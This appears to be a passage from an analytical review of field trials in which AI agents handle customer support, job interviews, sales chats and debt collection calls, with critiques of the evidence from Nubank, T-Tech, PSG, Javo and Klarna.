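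The part of the penalty that comes from poor performance should shrink as AI agents improve. In the channel experiment's example, raising the success rate from 40 to 80 percent would cut the average time with the chatbot from 44 seconds to 28, and only one customer in five would face the second queue, which people strongly dislike. The part that comes from suspicion could last longer, because a better AI agent also gives a company more reason to cut staff. But the experiments by Castelo and colleagues suggest that customers will prefer the bot if they can see that it is faster and solves the problem.

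Refusals may be an exception. Bain & Company's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* argues that a refusal feels less legitimate from a machine than from a person. SERVSIG's *When Robots Feel Less Judging Than Humans* (2026), a summary of academic research, reports that negative feedback is less threatening from a robot. These could both be right, since customers may be glad that nobody is judging them when they hear about their own poor progress, but want a person with the power to make an exception when they are refused a refund.

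Bain's claim needs more caution because Bain is a consultancy, and its article goes on to recommend that companies combine bots with AI-assisted workers. Surveys paid for by companies that sell support software are weaker evidence still. The sponsor chooses the questions, can withhold an unwelcome answer, and benefits if customers say they prefer the kind of service its software supports, whether that is bots or human workers. These surveys often ask whether customers prefer bots or people in general, without saying how long the queue is or how likely the bot is to succeed. In the channel experiment, those two facts changed people's choices far more reliably than the word "chatbot" did.

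## AI agents that handle support cases alone at two companies

When Alibaba tested an AI agent in 2024, a worker remained responsible for every chat, but Wang and colleagues found that customers still gave the agent lower ratings. Two companies have since published results for AI agents that serve customers without an assigned worker and hand off the cases they cannot finish. Both companies tested new versions in randomised trials, which give good evidence that the agents improved on older software. The evidence comparing the agents with workers is much weaker.

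### Grading new versions at Nubank

Nubank (2026), a Latin American digital bank, reported 135 million customers in June. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI agents that answer questions from the bank's customers. It gives the most detail on the card delivery agent, which helps people waiting for a new card and runs on OpenAI models from 2025. The agent looks up the tracking data, compares it with the expected date, and asks questions that depend on the address, such as whether the building has a concierge. If that doesn't solve the problem, it can order a replacement card. It transfers the customer to a worker when the problem falls outside its instructions, it cannot retrieve the data it needs, or it has low confidence in its answer.

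Before a new version of the AI agent reaches customers, an AI model grades its chats on several pass-or-fail checks, such as whether the agent collected a full address before sending a replacement card. To set up the grader, three analysts who knew the bank's rules labelled between 90 and 888 past chats for each check, and the majority decided each label. A program then rewrote the grader's instructions to bring its grades closer to the analysts' labels.

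On chats held back for testing, the grader agreed with the analysts 73 to 89 percent of the time. The highest figure was for the address check, which was tested on only 27 chats. Giving all of those chats the more common verdict would have matched the analysts 78 percent of the time, so the grader got only three more chats right than that.

Nubank drops versions that score badly in grading and gives the others to 1 percent of customers, then to more. Among the released versions of the card delivery agent, those with fewer failures in grading generally had larger gains in customer scores. But customers never used the rejected versions, so nobody knows whether Nubank dropped some that they would have liked.

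*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a further stage in which new versions talk to simulated customers. An AI model plays the customer, and the AI agent receives invented records, so it cannot send anyone a real card. When the researchers simulated four versions that Nubank had already released, the results correctly identified the best and the worst but swapped the middle two. The simulated customers also wrote far too much, with only 22 percent using 50 words or fewer in a whole chat, compared with 89 percent of real customers. The simulation is good enough to catch a clearly worse version, and Nubank tests smaller differences on real customers.

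### Gains over earlier software

Nubank measures quality mainly by a net promoter score from a survey straight after the contact. It also tracks a self-service rate, the share of sessions that customers complete with the AI agent without asking for a worker. Gupta and colleagues do not explain how the bank tells completed cases from abandoned ones, so this rate may have the same weakness as an automation rate. The table gives their results in percentage points.

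| Use | Net promoter score compared with expert workers | Change in net promoter score | Change in self-service rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card management | −1.1 | +38.3 | +4.8 |
| Product explanation | −6.2 | +12.3 | −1.5 |
| Credit limits | −7.1 | +4.5 | +7.5 |
| Card delivery | −10 | +37 | +29 |
| Debt management | −23.6 | +40 | +2.9 |

The two columns of changes compare each AI agent with earlier software, so they depend on how good that software was. The first card delivery agent could only search help articles and transfer customers to a worker, so a version that can track and replace a card should do much better. Gupta and colleagues blame temporary technical faults for the fall in self-service in product explanation.

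They publish no margins of error for these results, but Alcobaça and colleagues do for what appears to be the same card management test. The net promoter score rose by 36.7 points (plausible range 32.8 to 40.6), and self-service rose by 4.9 points (4.1 to 5.7). In a later test, Nubank replaced the OpenAI model behind this AI agent with Qwen3.5, a model that companies can run themselves. Self-service rose by another 8.8 points. The net promoter score changed by −1.2 points (−4.0 to +1.6), and the paper concludes that the new model matched the old one on satisfaction. That result would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of five points but fail one with a margin of three.

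Even a randomised test can mislead here, because Nubank measures the AI agents' scores separately from the workers'. Later versions of the card delivery agent detected frustrated customers and passed them to workers, which may have raised the agent's average by removing some of the lowest scores. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a company can raise satisfaction this way by accepting less self-service. Self-service rose in four of the five uses, so the AI agents were not simply passing more customers to workers, but they may still have passed on the angriest ones. Nubank could avoid the problem by averaging the scores of everyone who started with the AI agent, including those who finished with a worker.

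Gupta and colleagues mention repeat contacts only for debt management, where they say the rate "moved favorably" but give no figure. They also do not report how much worker time any of the five AI agents saved.

### The gap between Nubank's AI agents and its workers

In four of the five uses, the AI agent scored about 1 to 10 points below expert workers. In debt management the gap was 23.6 points, equivalent to about 12 in every 100 customers changing from enthusiasts to detractors. The debt management agent finds customers' overdue loans, calculates repayment plans and guides customers through them. Gupta and colleagues call this the hardest of the five uses because it requires both multi-step arithmetic and empathy.

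Nubank did not assign customers at random to the AI agent or a worker. Its workers receive the customers whom the AI agent could not help. These customers are likely to have harder problems and be in a worse mood, which probably lowers the workers' scores. On identical cases, the AI agents might therefore be further behind the workers than the table shows.

The published scores are also inconsistent if workers are treated as a fixed standard. The card delivery agent scored 10 points below workers, and the card management agent scored about 37 points above the card delivery agent. That should put the card management agent about 27 points above workers, but it scored 1.1 points below them. The card management agent covers a wider range of problems, so the older card delivery agent may have done much worse in that test than on card delivery alone. The workers' scores may also come from different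 kinds of cases. The card management agent's smaller gap therefore does not show that it is closer to replacing a worker than the card delivery agent is.

### Learning from workers' replies one claim at a time

The second company's AI agent answers questions about a bank's referral programme, which pays bonuses to customers who recruit their friends. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained it at the technology company T-Tech using 4,270 past support conversations. The agent can look up customers' applications and search the programme's rules but cannot change any records. It can answer the customer, ask a question, hand the case over to a worker, or send the customer back to general support.

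Training an AI agent to copy workers' past replies is risky because workers may rely on records that the agent cannot open. For example, if a worker checks such a record and tells a customer that a bonus will arrive on Friday, an agent trained to imitate the reply learns to promise dates without checking them. The researchers therefore used GPT-5.2 to split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and look for each one in the sources available to the agent. It found full support for 74.8 percent of the claims.

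Most of the other claims were probably true. About half of them concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete, and a manual review found worker errors in at most about 5 percent of the examples. The checking program also flagged gaps that weren't real. In a test on 100 examples, it found 90 percent of the real gaps, but only 66 percent of those it flagged were real. If those rates hold for all the claims, the true share without full support is closer to 18 percent than 25. Some of the gaps were in the company's own documents. For example, the written rules did not mention that a status update can take 96 hours, so an editor added it.

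During training, the AI agent produces eight responses to the same customer. Each response gets a reward, and training makes those that beat the average of the eight more likely. For a written answer, the reward is

reward = min(1, p × (0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2pq) × penalties.

Here p is precision, which measures how well the evidence that the AI agent looked up in that conversation supports the claims in its answer. Coverage, c, measures how fully the answer includes the worker's verified claims, and is lower if the answer misses what the customer needed. The last term rewards the AI agent for consulting the rules, and q is the share of the relevant sections it read. The values of p, c and q range from 0 to 1. The penalties are multipliers that shrink the reward for answers that are too long or break service rules, for example by telling an invited friend how much the inviter will earn.

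When a case requires no rules and no penalties apply, the reward is p × (0.3 + 0.7c), where p is precision and c is coverage. An accurate but incomplete answer, with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5, scores 0.65. An answer that includes everything the worker told the customer but adds unsupported claims, with a precision of 0.5 and a coverage of 1, scores 0.5. An earlier formula, 2pc ÷ (p + c), gave both answers 0.67. Changing the formula cut the share of answers with errors from 17.2 to 12.3 percent. GPT-5.5 measured these shares by checking 500 past conversations for unsupported statements, distorted facts and broken rules.

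Neither coverage nor precision works well as the only reward. When the researchers rewarded only coverage, 77 percent of answers contained errors, because nothing penalized the AI agent for making things up. Rewarding only precision lowered this to 25 percent, but the AI agent addressed the customer's need in only 62 percent of cases.

The researchers improved the reward further with comments from the company's quality assessors on 674 answers. They turned common complaints, such as the model confusing the inviter with the invited friend, into ten automatic checks. The final version made errors in 8.6 percent of its answers, compared with 13.6 percent for a version trained to imitate GPT-5.5. But it addressed the customer's need less often, in 71.5 percent of cases compared with 80.4 percent.

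T-Tech's results give less reason than Nubank's to trust grades given before release. The researchers trained another version of the agent to structure its answers the way workers do, and an AI judge preferred it to the final version in 74 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. But in a nine-day trial with 19,118 customers, it closed 78.6 percent of conversations without a worker, while the final version closed 84.4 percent.

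### Eight days against the old bot

T-Tech then randomly assigned customers to either the final version or the existing bot, which followed a decision tree with 20 fixed scenarios. Both could pass customers to workers, and each handled about 17,600 conversations.

| | Old bot | New AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Worker time per customer | 134 seconds | 93 seconds |
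| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Interactions with a consultation error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Mean customer rating | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Negative ratings | 18.8% | 20.4% |

The 30.4 percent fall in worker time per customer has a plausible range of 27.1 to 34.3 percent. Worker time per conversation fell by 34 percent. The share of conversations that needed a worker fell by 48 percent, from 36.7 to 19.2 percent, but the conversations that still needed one took longer. If the automated conversations took no worker time, each of the others took an average of 299 seconds with the old bot and 376 with the new AI agent. The AI agent was evidently finishing the easier cases, so a company that cut its staff in line with the automation rate would have too few workers.

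Fewer customers came back with the AI agent. The gap between the two groups was 5.2 percentage points after 48 hours but shrank to 2.9 after five days, because some customers came back later. Even the smaller gap is much larger than chance would produce with this many conversations. The AI agent therefore closed many more conversations without a worker and, at least over five days, did not leave more customers with an unsolved problem.

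The expert reviewers did not know which system had handled a conversation, and an error counted only if at least three of five reviewers chose the same category. Most of the improvement came from fewer actions unrelated to what the customer needed, which fell from 17.1 to 1.5 percent of interactions. A decision tree can easily cause this error by sending a customer down the wrong branch. Unrelated advice rose from 4.4 to 6.6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate review of 722 of the AI agent's conversations, experts found critical errors in 0.7 percent, below the company's limit of 5 percent. The paper gives no error rate for workers, so the review cannot show whether the AI agent's answers were better or worse than theirs.

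Unlike Gupta and colleagues, Stoianov and colleagues report customer ratings alongside the labour saved. The AI agent had a lower mean rating and more negative ratings than the old bot, but neither difference was statistically significant. Customers rated only 10.1 percent of conversations with the old bot and 8.8 percent with the AI agent. By a rough calculation from these figures, the true change in negative ratings could be anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 4. If the company could tolerate a rise of no more than 2 points, the AI agent would fail a non-inferiority test.

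Ratings did not improve even though experts found far fewer errors, perhaps partly because customers cannot always recognise a wrong answer. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated 150 simulated service chats, and their satisfaction scores were almost unrelated to whether the AI agent had completed the task. In a group of deliberately worsened versions, a chat that stopped halfway through the task got the highest rating. These raters had no problem of their own to solve, and a customer still waiting for a bonus would probably give lower ratings. Experts can also miss things that matter to customers, such as whether they wanted to talk to a person. Customers asked for a worker in 11.7 percent of conversations with the AI agent and 11.8 percent with the old bot.

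Ratings were lower after the company put the AI agent into regular use than during the test. From 21 September to 18 October 2026, the weekly average stayed between 4.08 and 4.10, about 0.3 points lower, while the automation rate rose to between 84 and 88 percent. Reviewers found errors in 12.1 percent of 13,615 consultations. The paper warns that the mix of customers may have changed, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the AI agent caused the drop in ratings. Keeping a small random share of customers on the old bot would have provided that comparison.

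The eight-day test measures the combined effect of everything that changed between the two systems, including the rules that editors added and a new tool for finding lost applications. The AI agent used that tool in only 2 percent of conversations, so the tool can explain at most 2 percentage points of the rise in automation. The referral programme is also a narrow subject, and an AI agent that can only read records has fewer ways to do harm than one that can move money.

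### A randomised comparison with workers

The test against the old bot provides little direct evidence about replacing workers. The new AI agent replaced a worker in roughly one conversation in six and the old bot in most of the others, and the averages combine the two. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar customers to the AI agent or a worker, as *Selling in the Wild* does for sales chats.

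T-Tech had already come close to this in support work. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned customers either to workers alone or to a system that automates part of the work, with about 15,500 customers in each group. The system learned from records of what workers clicked and wrote. Before each step that affects the customer, such as sending a message, a second model estimates how likely a worker would be to approve it. If the likelihood is too low, a worker takes over.

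Over seven days, worker time per customer fell 39 percent, from 227 to 139 seconds, and the system completed 45 percent of sessions alone, including some in which the customer stopped replying. Experts who did not know who or what had handled each chat scored the chats from 0 to 100 on the form the company uses to assess its employees. They found no significant difference in quality.

This is better evidence about replacing workers' labour than Nubank's gap of 1 to 10 points, because both groups received a similar mix of cases. However, the system it tests has workers in reserve, unlike an AI agent that has to finish every case. In an earlier stage, when workers reviewed each step, they accepted 87 percent of the system's clicks but only 51 percent of its written messages. Borovkov and colleagues report experts' opinion of the service alongside the 39 percent saving, but they give no customer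 ratings for the test.

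## AI in place of interviewers, sales staff and debt collectors

The clearest tests of an AI that takes over a whole conversation come from outside customer support. Companies have randomly assigned people to an AI or a human for job interviews, sales chats and debt collection calls. They could then check their own records to see whether the applicant was still employed a month later, the shopper bought anything or the borrower paid.

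### Interviewing applicants for service jobs

PSG Global Solutions, part of the outsourcing company Teleperformance, recruits customer service workers in the Philippines for large American and European companies. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) analysed the applications PSG received from March to June 2025. PSG randomly assigned 40,103 of them to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a group that could choose between the two.

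A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. The AI and the recruiters used the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics such as shift work, career goals and past jobs, and both could ask follow-up questions. The AI spoke by telephone and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants who finished the interview took a test of English and reasoning. A human recruiter then reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test scores and decided whether to offer a job, even when the AI had done the interview.

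The ranges and the last row of the table are calculated from the published counts.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Difference in points (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +1.0 (0.5 to 1.6) |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +1.0 (0.5 to 1.4) |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +0.8 (0.4 to 1.2) |
| Still employed after a month, among those who started | 82% | 82% | −0.2 (−3.3 to +2.9) |

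In relative terms, offers rose by 12 percent, job starts by 18 percent, and employment after a month by 17 percent. When asked to predict the results, only 15 percent of PSG's recruiters expected more offers after AI interviews, and only 13 percent expected better retention.

The higher offer rate alone would prove little, because recruiters knew which interviews the AI had done and may have judged them more generously than their own. But if recruiters had lowered their standards, the extra hires should have left sooner, and they did not. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* also reports no decline in hired workers' productivity. So PSG got more hires of about the same quality. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that people who started the job after an AI interview were 6 percent more likely to stay, but that figure covers everyone who accepted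 an offer, including those who never started.

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gain to more consistent interviews. The AI covered at least ten topics in half of its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. But much of that gap may come from recruiters deliberately cutting interviews short. Recruiters ended about 25 percent of their interviews early, and the AI about 7 percent, because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the office. Some of those applicants might have been hired and stayed in the job if the interview had continued.

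Speed may also have helped, because the AI could call as soon as an applicant was ready, and applicants in this industry often apply to several recruitment companies at once. A company could get the same benefit by hiring enough recruiters to call everyone promptly, but at a much higher cost.

The AI achieved its results even though, in 5 percent of its interviews, the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI, and in another 7 percent the system broke down.

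Applicants who answered a survey were about as willing to recommend PSG after an AI interview (8.97 out of 10) as after a human one (8.84). Based on the published test result, the difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 0.1 points to a gain of about 0.35, so any harm was small among those who answered. Applicants interviewed by the AI found the conversation less natural, but fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3 percent, compared with 6.0 percent of those interviewed by a person). Only 14 percent of the people PSG surveyed responded, and those who had hung up on the AI may have been especially unlikely to respond.

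In the group that could choose, 78 percent of those who made a choice picked the AI. This contrasts with customers' reluctance to use chatbots, but here the AI was usually available at once and could complete the interview, so nobody risked having to queue again for a person. The way PSG offered the choice may also have favoured the AI. Applicants who did not respond to the invitation got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they preferred. Among applicants who came to a PSG office, where recruiters asked the question, the share was 69 percent.

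Applicants who chose the AI scored slightly worse on both tests than those who chose a recruiter. A company that offers a choice therefore cannot attribute the difference in the two groups' results to the interviewer.

Recruiters also trusted the AI's interviews less than their own. After adjusting for differences between applicants, a one standard deviation rise in the interview score was associated with a 10-percentage-point higher chance of an offer when the recruiter had done the interview, but only 7 points when the AI had. After AI interviews, recruiters gave more weight to the English test. Some of the AI's success may depend on recruiters also having those test scores.

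Jabarian told Chicago Booth that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best. He took an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist after the experiment ended.

### Selling against a website's own chat staff

Unlike interviewers, who mainly have to collect information, salespeople have to change what someone does. *Selling in the Wild* tested an AI agent called Javo on 100 websites from May to September 2026. Javo's maker had trained it on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Twenty of the sites, most of them selling furniture, hotel rooms or holiday rentals, already had workers answering live chats. These sites randomly assigned each visitor to no chat, a worker, Javo, or a similar AI agent running on OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2.

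The comparison with workers covers visitors who first arrived while workers were on duty. Javo introduced itself as an AI. Purchases in the table include bookings and qualified sales leads.

| | Workers | Javo |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who chatted and then purchased | 11.20% | 11.26% |
| Mean customer rating | 4.43 | 4.42 |
| Cost per conversation | $3.40 | $0.06 |

The study used a non-inferiority margin of 10 percent, on the reasoning that a site would accept a modest loss of sales for a much cheaper conversation. The margin is relative, so it allowed Javo a purchase rate as low as 10.1 percent. The estimated difference was a gain of 0.5 percent, with a plausible range from a loss of 5 percent to a gain of 6 percent. Javo passed because the largest plausible loss was within the margin.

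The paper's results use a stricter margin of 7 percent, with no explanation for the change. Javo passes with either margin, so the change does not affect the outcome. But the author, Benjamin Tannenbaum, runs the company that sells Javo. He does not claim that the study was registered or that its statistics were independently reviewed, so readers have to rely on his word for which margin he chose in advance.

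At the bad end of the range, a site would lose about six purchases and save $3,340 per 1,000 conversations. It would lose money overall only if it made more than about $600 of profit on each lost purchase. Some furniture orders might be that profitable, but most sales are not. However, Javo's six cents cover only running and monitoring the model, and a site would also have to pay whatever the maker charges.

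A more serious weakness is that the comparison leaves out visitors who never wrote a message. Random assignment made the visitors to each version of the site alike, but those who chose to chat may still have differed between versions. This could favour Javo, because a shopper who leaves the site after reading that the chat is with an AI does not count against it. It could instead favour the workers if Javo's automatic greeting drew in casual browsers who were unlikely to buy.

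Counting every visitor in each group, whether or not they chatted, would solve this. Tannenbaum planned to make that comparison with workers and to check how the chatting visitors differed, but the results include neither. The trial was large enough to make the comparison worthwhile. Under the paper's planning assumptions, a 10 percent fall in purchases among visitors who chat would cut total purchases by about 4 percent. With roughly 450,000 visitors in each group, the estimate would have been precise to within about 3 percent.

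The paper does count every visitor when it compares Javo with no chat. On the 85 sites that sold something directly, revenue per visitor was 10 percent higher with Javo (plausible range 5.1 to 14.9 percent). This is evidence that Javo is better than no chat, but it doesn't show that a site could dismiss its chat workers without losing sales. The result also needs an outside check, because the paper pools the sites in two ways that weight them differently, and both give exactly the same estimate and range, which would be a surprising coincidence.

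### What happens when the AI says it is an AI

Earlier evidence suggested that disclosure would ruin an AI's sales. In a field experiment that Luo, Tong and colleagues published in 2019, AI callers offered customers a loan renewal. As *Selling in the Wild* recounts, AI callers that did not disclose what they were sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the AI disclosed itself before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80 percent. By those ratios, the disclosed AI sold slightly less than a novice. Customers also rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, according to Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*

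Javo matched workers in 2026 while disclosing that it was an AI, and only one applicant in 20 refused to continue with PSG's AI interviewer. The situations differ too much to conclude from this that people have got used to AI. The loan customers received a sales call, whereas the applicants wanted a job and the shoppers in the comparison had chosen to write a message. Many of the customers lost in 2019 may have reacted as soon as they heard the disclosure, and Javo's comparison with workers leaves out shoppers who react that way.

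Measuring the effect of disclosure today would require using the same AI with everyone but telling only some people that it is AI. Neither newer experiment did this, and few companies now could. California has a bot disclosure law, and the European Union's transparency rules for AI that talks to people have applied since August 2026. For a company that must disclose anyway, the useful comparison is the one Tannenbaum set out to make, between a seller that discloses it is AI and a human worker, provided it counts everyone.

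### Calling borrowers who are late with a payment

Choi and colleagues found that AI callers did clearly worse than workers at collecting missed loan payments for a Chinese online lender in 2021 and 2022. The AI callers were much cruder than Javo or PSG's interviewer. They spoke in an obviously synthetic voice, sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and answered from a script. They usually asked for payment within two hours and warned of late fees and a damaged credit record.

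Each month, the lender randomly selected a tenth of its larger new cases, and the researchers used those in which the borrower was late for the second time. In half of these cases, workers made all the calls. In the other half, the AI called from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and workers took over on the sixth.

Choi and colleagues measure how much of the overdue amount the lender recovered, counting later payments for slightly less:

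share collected = Σ [paymentₜ ÷ (1 + r)^(t − 2)] ÷ amount overdue on day 2.

Here t is the number of days since the due date and r is the daily discount rate, 0.066 percent, or about 24 percent a year. The next table shows the gap between cases that began with the AI and cases that workers handled throughout.

| Days past due | Gap in share collected, in points |
|---|---|
| 2 | −9 |
| 5 | −12 |
| 10 | −2 |
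| 30 | −0.8 |
| 360 | −0.7 |

By the fifth day, workers had collected about 50 percent of what borrowers owed and the AI about 38 percent. Workers then took over from the AI and closed most of the gap within five days. A year later, after only four days of AI calls, the remaining loss was about 1 percent of the money collected.

The lender left almost all debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less with the AI permanently, while workers took over larger ones by the sixth day. In a second comparison, between debts just below and just above that limit, the AI was 9 points behind after a month and about 5 points behind after a year.

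The size of this gap is less certain. On the second day, the AI was also handling about 80 percent of the debts just above the limit, but the gap was already 4 points. If workers' calls to the other 20 percent caused all of it, they would have had to bring in 20 points more than the AI's calls, over twice the advantage in the randomised test, so something else may have differed at the limit.

Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also more likely to miss later payments, by 2.3 percentage points for the next payment and 1.3 for the twelfth. The researchers interpret this as lasting alienation from the lender. They point out that borrowers whose first call came at a weekend or from a junior worker also paid less at first but soon caught up. But those calls were much more effective than the AI's, so they do not show whether a human caller as ineffective as the AI would have caused lasting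 damage.

Another possible explanation comes from the lender's rules, which generally gave borrowers who fell behind again the same kind of first caller as before. Borrowers in the AI group could therefore learn that paying late led to a few days of recorded-sounding calls rather than a conversation with a person, and might worry less about the next due date. The lender would still lose money by using AI callers, but the loss would come from continuing the calls rather than from lasting resentment over four days of them.

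Improving the AI helped less than the AI's own early results suggested. The share collected by the fifth day rose by 3 percentage points between the first and fourth versions in the study. But the better AI had already collected from the easier borrowers, so workers collected about 2 points less on the sixth day, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

The lender's savings on pay did not clearly make up for the lost repayments. Net of workers' pay, the two arrangements were about level after a year if every debt counts equally, but starting with the AI was still 0.39 points worse if debts are weighted by the amount owed. These figures leave out the cost of recruiting, training and managing more than 2,000 workers and the cost of developing the software.

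### Why borrowers kept fewer promises to the AI

The AI and the workers both tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. In the first call each borrower answered, the AI got a promise from 44 percent, 21 percentage points fewer than workers got. Borrowers who had promised a worker were 20 points more likely to pay by the end of the day than those who had promised the AI. Among borrowers who made no promise, the difference was 6 points.

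Differences in how the lender recorded promises do not explain this. Workers could count a promise to pay by the end of the next day, while the AI counted only promises to pay the same day, which should have made promises to the AI look more reliable. But when a research assistant read 100 calls that the AI had labelled as promises, 16 contained no promise. By a rough calculation, those errors account for only two or three of the 20 points.

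Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep a promise made to a machine. This is plausible, but the AI was also bad at conversation. Its calls lasted 28 seconds on average, compared with 47 for workers, and a borrower who gets a scripted answer to a real difficulty may say "yes" just to end the call. Borrowers were about as likely to hang up on a worker in the first ten seconds as on the AI, so the AI's problem was not mainly that people hung up on hearing it.

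Workers also had other ways to apply pressure. Until April 2022, they often phoned borrowers' parents or colleagues, and by the fourth day they did so far more than the AI. The lender then stopped all such calls during the first four days, and the AI's deficit through the fourth day shrank from 13.3 to 9.4 points. Part of the workers' advantage therefore came from embarrassing borrowers rather than persuading them. Workers also called more often and left less time between calls, which the researchers estimate explains up to about 3 points of the AI's 9-point deficit on the second day.

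*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports the opposite result from another pair of field experiments. AI callers that did not disclose that they were AI collected 49 to 94 percent more than workers when the AI displayed an emotion that suited the situation. Borrowers who believed they were talking to a person may have felt bound by what they said. Or the AI may have been better at the job, since it displayed the required emotions more accurately than workers did. Either way, a lender that has to disclose its AI can take little reassurance from this result.

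### What the person had been contributing

PSG's applicants wanted to be interviewed, so the interviewer did not need to win them over. The recruiter's freedom to depart from the guide helped less than PSG's staff assumed, and may have led the company to miss some good hires. Software is well suited to asking every applicant every question.

Selling took more skill, but a model could learn much of that skill from transcripts. Javo asked about the customer's needs before recommending anything in 82 percent of chats, compared with 81 percent for workers. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, did so in only 61 percent, despite being instructed to. Javo also handled objections successfully in 60 percent of chats, compared with 57 percent for workers and 39 percent for GPT-5.2. Across all 100 sites, the share of chatting visitors who bought something was 21.6 percent higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2.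 If that gap also held on the 20 staffed sites, GPT-5.2 would have sold about 17 percent less than workers and failed the non-inferiority test.

In debt collection, the worker may have added something that better wording cannot, because the borrower had to give something up and made the promise to another person. Customer support seldom requires this, but it sometimes does, for example when a customer has to agree to a repayment plan. Of Nubank's AI agents, the one for debt management also trailed workers by far the most, though it also had to do harder arithmetic. A lender could measure how much the person matters by having a current AI agent explain the debt and the options in every call, and a worker join a random half of the calls to ask for the promise to pay.

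## Klarna and Commonwealth Bank: support jobs cut and partly restored

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, are the best-known cases of AI replacing support workers, though neither was a trial. Each company announced that AI had taken over work that people used to do, and each later said it had made a mistake. Klarna's AI agent still handles most of its support chats, and the error Commonwealth Bank admitted concerned how many calls its workers would receive. Press accounts nevertheless often treat such stories as proof that the technology failed.

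### Klarna's claims in February 2024

Klarna lets shoppers pay for purchases later or in instalments. In early 2024 it launched an AI agent, built on OpenAI's models, to handle customer chats, such as those about refunds and returns. Klarna calls it an "AI assistant", but it serves customers directly. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that support workers already had a separate AI tool to speed up their work.

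On 27 February, a month after the launch, Klarna issued a press release that The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot* quotes at length. OpenAI lists the same results on its own website:

- The AI agent had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's support chats.
- It was doing the work of 700 full-time workers.
- Customers were as satisfied with it as with workers.
- Repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent.
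- Customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before.
- Klarna expected it to improve profit by $40 million in 2024.

Klarna's AI agent handled two-thirds of the chats, but Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the company normally needed about 3,000 support workers and now needed 700 fewer, a reduction of less than a quarter. Some workers probably answered phone calls and e-mails, which the chat figure leaves out. The AI agent probably also finished the easier chats and left the longer ones to workers, as T-Tech's did in 2026.

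The figure of 700 is also hard to reconcile with the old time of 11 minutes per chat. If 700 workers shared 2.3 million chats a month, each would handle about 3,300, or 20 an hour in a 160-hour month. At 11 minutes per chat, each worker would need nearly four chats open at all times, while Alibaba's workers had about three open. Either the 11 minutes included time in a queue, or a worker would have finished many of the AI agent's chats faster than average. Either way, the drop to two minutes overstates how much faster the AI agent was than a worker on the same problem.

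The $40 million was a forecast. Siemiatkowski described it as the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for outside customer service suppliers and what it now expected to pay them. It comes to about $57,000 for each of the 700 workers. By his description, it excludes the cost of running the AI agent.

### The missing quality figures

Klarna has never published the satisfaction scores behind its claim that the AI agent matched its workers. It has not said how many customers gave a rating, or whether a chat that the AI agent passed to a worker counted towards the agent's score or the worker's. Even equal scores would be hard to interpret, because the AI agent and the workers handled different problems.

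Klarna's claim about repeat inquiries also omits the two rates it compared. A fall from 8 to 6 percent and a fall from 40 to 30 percent are both reductions of a quarter, but the second spares five times as many customers from having to come back. Klarna did not say how soon a customer had to return to be counted, or whether the comparison was between the AI agent and workers or between two periods.

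Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the company's key measure was whether the AI agent made fewer and less severe mistakes than people. Klarna has not published error rates for either. It also has not published resolution or escalation rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 2.3 million conversations ended with a solved problem.

The claims may still be true, but speed is not a substitute for the missing figures. Alibaba's AI agent, tested later the same year, finished chats in about half the usual time but received much lower ratings. Klarna also had a reason to present its results favourably, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fintech Takes, a newsletter that examined the prospectus, noted that much of Klarna's pitch to investors relied on lower operating costs, which the company credited mainly to AI.

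### What Klarna changed in 2025

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost when organising its customer service, and that this had lowered quality. Klarna started a pilot in which support staff work remotely and flexibly, an arrangement he compared to Uber's. The company hoped to recruit students and people in rural areas. Siemiatkowski said customers should always be able to reach a person.

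However, Klarna said in its first-quarter results, published the same month, that customer satisfaction had remained steady since the AI agent's launch and that support costs per transaction had fallen from $0.32 to $0.19 in two years, according to the trade publication CX Dive (2025).

Both statements could be accurate. Average satisfaction can hold steady while some customers get worse service, as happened at Alibaba when workers supervised its AI agent. Siemiatkowski may also have meant the service from Klarna's outsourced workers, which the company had long treated as a cost to keep down. Or quality may have fallen in ways that did not show up in the satisfaction score, since many customers never give a rating. Klarna has not published the data that would distinguish between these explanations.

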